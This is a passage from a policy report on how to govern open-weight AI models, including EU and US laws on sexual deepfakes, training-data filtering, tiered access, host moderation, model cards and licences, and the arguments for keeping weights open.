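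The technical argument is partly right. The site had 1.5 million apps, each running its author's own code, so Hugging Face cannot simply add one filter that covers them all. But authors can add a check themselves, and the few who did mostly used a free one that comes with Stable Diffusion. Hugging Face could require such a check in any image editor it hosts.

It could also test the apps instead of watching each request. Within days of the letter, the researchers had built a prototype that tests whether an app can produce such images, according to an August update to AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026). They ran it on Hugging Face's apps and concluded that automatic detection was feasible. An author could still change an app after it passed, so the site would need to repeat the test.

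France's High Commissioner for Children, Sarah El Haïry, took the findings to the European Commission, the police service that handles reports of illegal online content, and the media regulator, according to *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026). There is no public evidence of a repeat audit, so it is unclear whether the share of apps with safeguards has risen since July.

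### Laws about images and laws about tools

The US Take It Down Act, which mainly concerns images, made it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of a person, including AI-made ones, without their consent. It also set a deadline of 19 May 2026 for websites that host users' content to set up a way for victims to report such images, which the sites must remove within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission enforces that duty.

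The removal duty should help people whose pictures are already circulating, but it does little to limit the supply of models. An adapter is not an image, so a victim who found a model of herself on Hugging Face probably could not use the Act to have it removed, unless its page displayed explicit samples. Transformer noted in July 2025 that neither the United States nor Britain had explicitly banned distributing the tools.

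The European Union has gone further, with a 2024 directive that requires member states to criminalize publishing sexual deepfakes without consent and a later amendment to its AI Act that bans the tools. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, as the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) confirms. Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) explains that nobody may sell, put into service or use an AI system that makes realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without explicit consent. The ban also covers child sexual abuse material. Companies that break it face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

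The ban also affects general-purpose tools. According to *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026), providers must build in adequate technical safeguards, such as abuse detection, before they offer a system in the EU. Before the ban took effect, Stan reported the objection that it would miss its target because the tools that undress people were on Hugging Face as well as in apps. The ban's wording seems broad enough to cover an image editor that runs on Hugging Face without safeguards. It is less clear whether the law would treat the app's author or Hugging Face as the provider, or whether an adapter on its own counts as an AI system.

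On the afternoon of 2 December, the first day of the EU ban, nine of the ten most popular undressing sites were still available in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026), which cited research for Green members of the European Parliament. The tenth, which came under Estonian law, appeared to have gone offline. The sites had drawn more than 38 million visits worldwide in October, over six million of them from the EU. Lena Schilling, an Austrian member of the parliament and herself a target of deepfakes, compared an unenforced ban to "a speed limit without speed cameras".

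One afternoon is too soon to judge the law, since regulators may take months to bring a case. The Commission began by asking Apple, Google and Meta how they were keeping undressing tools from spreading. Like Civitai's payment processors, these companies control services the tools' makers want, in this case app stores and advertising.

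## Which of the older arrangements could work for open-weight models?

The older arrangement most likely to work for open-weight models is control by the sites that host them. Leaving dangerous material out of a model's training data can also help, though far more against some harms than others. Exams, call signs and club privileges worked because somebody could withhold something people wanted or notice how they used it. Unlike a rocket motor, a downloaded model lasts indefinitely and costs almost nothing to copy, and its maker cannot recall it. People run it in private, and the harm often falls on outsiders.

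| Older arrangement | Counterpart for models | What the original relied on | Does that hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam (ham radio) | Test before downloading | A licence the government could withhold; listeners who noticed breaches | Hardly |
| Certified product (rocket motors) | Training without dangerous material, plus outside tests | Few makers, who needed approval; repeat purchases | Few makers, but one download is enough |
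| Traceability (call signs) | Verified accounts; records of parent models | A name attached to each act | For publishers, not for users |
| Club privileges (large rockets) | Stronger models for vetted groups | Something outsiders could not get | Only while nobody publishes comparable weights |
| Control by a host or payment firm (NoSleep, Civitai) | Removal from hubs; refusal to process payments | One main place to post, or a need for income | Partly |

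### A test before downloading

A hub could require a short test before anyone downloads a capable model, as the FAA does for drone flyers, but this would give less control than ham radio's exam did. The government could withhold a ham radio licence, and anyone on the band could hear how a licence holder used the radio. Someone who passes a test for a model can send copies to a thousand people who haven't, and nobody sees what any of them does with it.

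A test would also screen for knowledge, which the worst offenders already have. Somebody who wants to undress a colleague in a photograph knows that she would object. Tests are better suited to ignorance, such as that of hams who use FT8 on bands their licence doesn't cover. Some model publishers also break rules out of ignorance, for example by misreading the AI Act. The hub could easily remind them of the rules on the upload page, which it controls, as NoSleep does in its comment box.

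### Leaving the dangerous part out of the product

The closest match to the factory-made rocket motor is a model whose maker keeps dangerous material out of its training data. Refusals added in later training are no substitute, because users can easily remove them. Teaching a model something it never learned takes more data and effort than removing its refusals.

The Chinese company Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model launched in October 2026. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot had noticed that the model became better at exploiting software flaws as training went on. It traced this to security material in the model's general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

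Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts. Each had three attempts to break into software that had recently disclosed flaws, such as the Linux kernel, while the software's protections were switched on. The scores for the other two models come from Constantin (2026), *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

| Model | Tasks solved |
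|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But without them, the new model would have scored 57 points higher than its predecessor, and the cuts reduced that gain by only about a sixth. Anyone who wanted the strongest open model for this test could have used DeepSeek's instead.

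Moonshot ran that test itself, but outside testing also suggests that the released model is capable at hacking. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, compared it with an Anthropic model from June on three new simulated networks. The two performed about equally well, though neither completed the institute's hardest network. No open-weight model had reached that level before.

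Filtering seems to have worked better against sexual images. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compared three generations of Stable Diffusion, an open image model. Its maker, Stability AI, trained the first on web pictures that included pornography, filtered out adult pictures for the second, and apparently returned to unfiltered data for the third, SDXL. The researchers searched Civitai for sexual images and for modified models tagged as adult.

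| Generation | Sexual images found | Adult models | Adult models per other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.x (2022) | over 179,000 | 37,075 | 0.49 |
| 2.x (late 2022), filtered | 128 | 186 | 0.20 |
| SDXL (2023) | over 300,000 | 19,015 | 0.69 |

The raw counts exaggerate the filter's effect because people hardly used the second generation for anything. The ratios imply that Civitai had only about 900 other models based on it, against some 76,000 based on the first. The share of adult models was still much lower for the second generation. Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge that changes in the models' design or in users' tastes may also have contributed.

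The difference between hacking and pornography probably arises because image models are bad at drawing things that were rare in their training data, while a model that is good at programming has already learned much of what an attacker needs. Removing that knowledge would also make the model worse at programming, which many of its customers want it for. Filters also vary in quality. Alibaba reported filtering the data for its Wan 2.1 video model, yet the Wan family is disproportionately popular for sexual videos. Alibaba gave few details of its filter, so outsiders can't tell what went wrong.

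Rocketry had the advantage that shops did not sell uncertified motors alongside certified ones. When Stability AI released a filtered version of Stable Diffusion, the unfiltered version stayed online. Users complained about the new model and kept the old one, and the company apparently gave in.

The number of makers is more encouraging. Few companies can afford to train a leading model, so an outside tester could examine each one before its weights are released. Something like this happened with Kimi K3, which Moonshot launched on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish as open weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British institute and its American counterpart, found it well below the newest frontier models at cyber tasks. But neither body certifies models or could have stopped the release.

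Few developers seem to run the most relevant test, which is to check what a model can do after someone has deliberately retrained it for sexual material. Kamachee and colleagues looked at ten popular families of open video models and found no developer that reported doing this. They asked all ten for more information, and one replied briefly.

### Names for publishers but not for users

Ham radio operators give a call sign on the air, but nothing identifies the person using an open-weight model. Once someone has a copy of the weights, they can pass it on, and the developer has no record of what they ask the model. Forkast points out that Kimi K3's 1.4 terabytes of weights can run on machines with no network connection.

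Checking the identity of people who download a model would reveal only the first holder of each copy. It might deter some casual misuse, but it would burden every researcher and hobbyist, and a determined person could get the file from somebody else. Marks hidden in a model's output could help investigators work out which model made a picture, but not who ran it.

Traceability is more promising for publishers, who need an account to upload anything. A hub could verify the identity of people whose models reach a large audience, or at least ban accounts that disguise what they upload. Tracing models to their parents also works fairly well. 10a Labs identified the parent of nearly all the uncensored models it studied. This helps a developer learn what became of its model, but not who used it.

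### Stronger models for recognised groups

In hobby rocketry, anyone can fly a small rocket, but flying a large one requires certification. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose something similar for AI, with three tiers.

| Tier | Intended use | Weights | What users must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI for Learning | Education and basic skills | Open | Nothing; they can stay anonymous |
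| AI for Exploration | Research and development | Open or restricted, depending on capability | Register, prove identity and accept terms that tighten as capability rises |
| Frontier AI | The most demanding and consequential work | Not public | Belong to a vetted organisation and accept logging |

An assessor would rate each system on its capability, autonomy, declared use and safety record, and on the stakes of the field it works in. The highest rating would decide the tier, so a company couldn't get a powerful agent into the open tier by calling it educational. Toh and Jain want independent bodies, rather than developers, to set the tiers.

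Rocketry's certification works because flyers can't easily buy large motors without it. Tiered access for models would similarly depend on nobody publishing the weights of top-tier models. That condition is already in doubt, because anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which would presumably belong in the vetted tier. Constantin reports that it scored 65.7% on a test of programming agents, by Moonshot's figures, just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%.

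Toh and Jain suggest that an international body could set standards for access tiers, as the Internet Engineering Task Force does for internet protocols. But the task force can't enforce its standards, and companies follow them largely because equipment that ignores them can't communicate with the rest of the network. A model released in breach of an access tier would still work, so governments would have to agree on the tiers and enforce them.

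Tiers make more sense for models that companies haven't yet published. A developer could give security researchers a model some months before everyone else, so they could repair flaws first. Kamachee and colleagues similarly recommend staged release, because a company can study misuse and fix problems while it still holds the only copy.

The people who decide whom to recognise could also repeat ham radio's exclusions, or turn away independent researchers, as one applicant for Llama suspected Meta had done. Any vetting scheme should give reasons for refusals and allow appeals.

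### Pressure on hosts and payment firms

Model hubs have less control than NoSleep's moderators but more than Usenet's volunteers. A hub can delete a page, but not the copies people have already downloaded. After the 2025 ban, members used such copies to move models from Civitai to Hugging Face.

Kamachee and colleagues nevertheless regard hosts and original developers as the best places to intervene, because there are few of them and very many people who modify or use models. They argue that obstacles reduce harm even when determined people get around them, and they reject the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument that one company's care is useless if another is careless. The Civitai ban is consistent with their view, though nobody measured its effect on abuse.

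Hosts still have plenty to do. In May 2026 the researchers searched Civitai and Hugging Face for words common in the names of abusive image models and found over 29,000 matches. A matching name doesn't prove that a model was made for abuse, so staff would have to look at the models themselves.

Hosts can handle some problems better than others. An adapter that imitates one woman has an obvious purpose, and removing it has little effect on other users. Removing a general model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro because some people use it for hacking would inconvenience many legitimate users, and its maker could still distribute it from its own site.

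A host also needs a reason to act, because the victims are seldom its customers. Civitai acted under pressure from payment processors. Processors have less influence over volunteers who share files for free, and they are poor judges of what should be public, since they can force a site to drop lawful material they find embarrassing as well as deepfakes. Laws that place a duty on hosts and allow appeals would apply the same pressure more accountably.

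### When a hobbyist becomes a provider

The EU's AI Act places its duties for general-purpose models on the provider, roughly whoever puts a model on the market. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, someone who fine-tunes another company's model becomes a provider only in exceptional circumstances, when the modification uses more than one-third of the computing power used to train the original.

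If training the original model took 10^24 operations, for example, the threshold would be about 3.3 × 10^23. Training an adapter for fifteen minutes on a home computer takes far fewer. A modifier who exceeds the threshold takes on duties only for the changes.

The one-third figure is a proxy for a broader test, which Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) describes as whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models). CMS's *General-purpose AI models* calls the threshold indicative, so the Commission may have some room to depart from it.

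The threshold spares hobbyists a lot of paperwork, but it is based on computing power rather than danger, and someone who strips a model's safeguards will normally stay far below it. Other parts of the Act can still apply, including December's ban on undressing tools, which applies regardless of computing power.

The Act also exempts open-source models from some of its requirements. Providers who publish a model's weights and basic information, under a licence that lets people freely use, change and share it, don't have to prepare the technical documentation that other providers must prepare for regulators and for companies building on their models. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. The law therefore puts the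 fewest duties on small open models and the most on the largest models, which is sensible given how few companies make them. But it leaves almost nobody responsible for what happens to a model between its release and its use.

### Safety cards and licences that agree

Better documents could fill part of that gap. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the cards of the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026.

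| Feature | Share of the top 500 |
|---|---|
| Model card | 99.6% |
| Explicit licence | 85.0% |
| Some safety information | 75.2% |
| Policy on acceptable uses | 21.2% |

Nearly all the leading models have cards, compared with two-thirds of models on the whole site. But the safety sections often give only general warnings, such as that a model may produce harmful content, and don't describe any tests. Among these 500 models, the number of downloads had almost no relation to how much the card covered risk and safety, so publishers evidently don't need to explain the risks to attract users.

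Chae and colleagues propose three changes. A standard safety card would describe which models influenced a new one, how its makers trained it to behave, and how it performed in safety tests. A standard use policy would state what people may not do with the model. A licence written for open-weight models would make the policy binding.

The licence is needed because the usual ones contradict use policies. Under the Open Source Initiative's definition, an open-source licence can't discriminate between fields of use, and common licences such as Apache 2.0 grant broad rights without limiting the purpose of use. About 61% of the 500 models had such permissive licences. Alibaba, for instance, publishes a usage policy for its Qwen models, but releases most of them under Apache 2.0 and doesn't mention the policy on their model cards, so a user could reasonably follow the licence without ever hearing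 of the policy.

Even a consistent licence may not bind anyone. Courts may decide that weights have no human author and so no copyright, which would remove the usual basis for a licence. American courts have also been sceptical of terms that people could reach only through a link and never agreed to.

Such terms seem to have mattered less for video models than what the models could do and how users regarded them. Of the four families of video models that Kamachee and colleagues found were disproportionately used for sexual content, two had licences that forbid non-consensual intimate imagery. Another family, Mochi 1, had no such clause and hardly featured in sexual content. The sample was only ten families, however, and much of the sexual content may not breach the licences.

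The safety card resembles the leaflet in every model rocket box, which gave teachers and parents rules to enforce. Companies that build on open models could use the cards in the same way, because they have lawyers and customers and could lose their reputations. The cards would do little about anonymous users, but a company that reports no safety tests would at least have to leave that part of its card blank for others to see.

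### The case for leaving weights open

The arguments for openness are strong, and Toh and Jain, who oppose publishing frontier weights, accept many of them. Open weights let researchers reproduce each other's results and let outsiders audit a model without its maker's permission. Small language communities can adapt a model themselves when no large company would do it for them. A clinic can analyse patient records on its own computers instead of sending them to a supplier. Anyone with a copy can keep using it if the company raises its prices, changes the model or closes, so for these users the permanence that worries critics is a large part of the benefit.

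Open models also help smaller companies compete with the few that can train their own. Fortune (2026) reports that the coding company Cursor used a Kimi model to help build its agent, and that the delivery firm DoorDash uses Kimi for some of its lower-level work. Thinking Machines, an American AI developer, used another Kimi model to generate early training data for its own model. Restricting open models would therefore affect ordinary businesses as well as attackers.

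Moonshot adds that open access helps defenders, such as teams checking old software that rarely gets a security review. This is plausible, though defenders have to find and repair many flaws, while an attacker may need only one. Keeping weights closed doesn't guarantee safety either. Kamachee and colleagues note that around the end of 2025, people misused the image editor in Grok, a closed model, to make up to 7,751 sexualised images an hour.

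According to Toh and Jain, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration found in 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights. The agency compared the risks with those that closed models and existing technology already posed. It also recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor open models and act if they became more dangerous.

### What has changed since 2024

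Open models have become much more capable and have moved closer to the best closed ones in hacking. In July 2026 the UK institute estimated that they trailed by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025 (Import AI, 2026). On 70 narrow tests, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 performed most like a Claude model released 4.3 months earlier. The Decoder quotes the institute's warning of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". The institute's December results suggest that the gap has broadly held since July, while open models have become more capable.

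Attackers are also using open-weight models. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said that attacks using AI had risen markedly since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the agency attributed much of the fall in attackers' costs to freely available hacking tools combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers provide illicit access to models that companies host.

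This weakens the 2024 conclusion but doesn't overturn it. The attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness, and the agency thought ordinary good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it saw. Since attackers were also buying access to hosted models, restricting open ones might have raised their costs without stopping them. The agency didn't publish how much of the activity relied on open models and how much on hosted ones, which is the figure most needed to decide on restrictions.

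American policy still doesn't appear to restrict publishing weights as such. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open models and let developers decide whether to release them. The White House framework for early government access to leading models, due on 1 August 2026 under an executive order, is voluntary. Kimi K3's weights came out a week before that deadline, according to Forkast. The government has put more pressure on what goes into Chinese models. It has restricted chip exports and accused Moonshot of training K3 on the output of Anthropic's Fable model.

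A ban on American open weights would leave the leading Chinese ones available. Governments may gain more from the four to seven months before open models catch up with closed ones than from a ban, because they can use that time to find out what the next open models will be able to do and help organisations fix the weaknesses those models will find.
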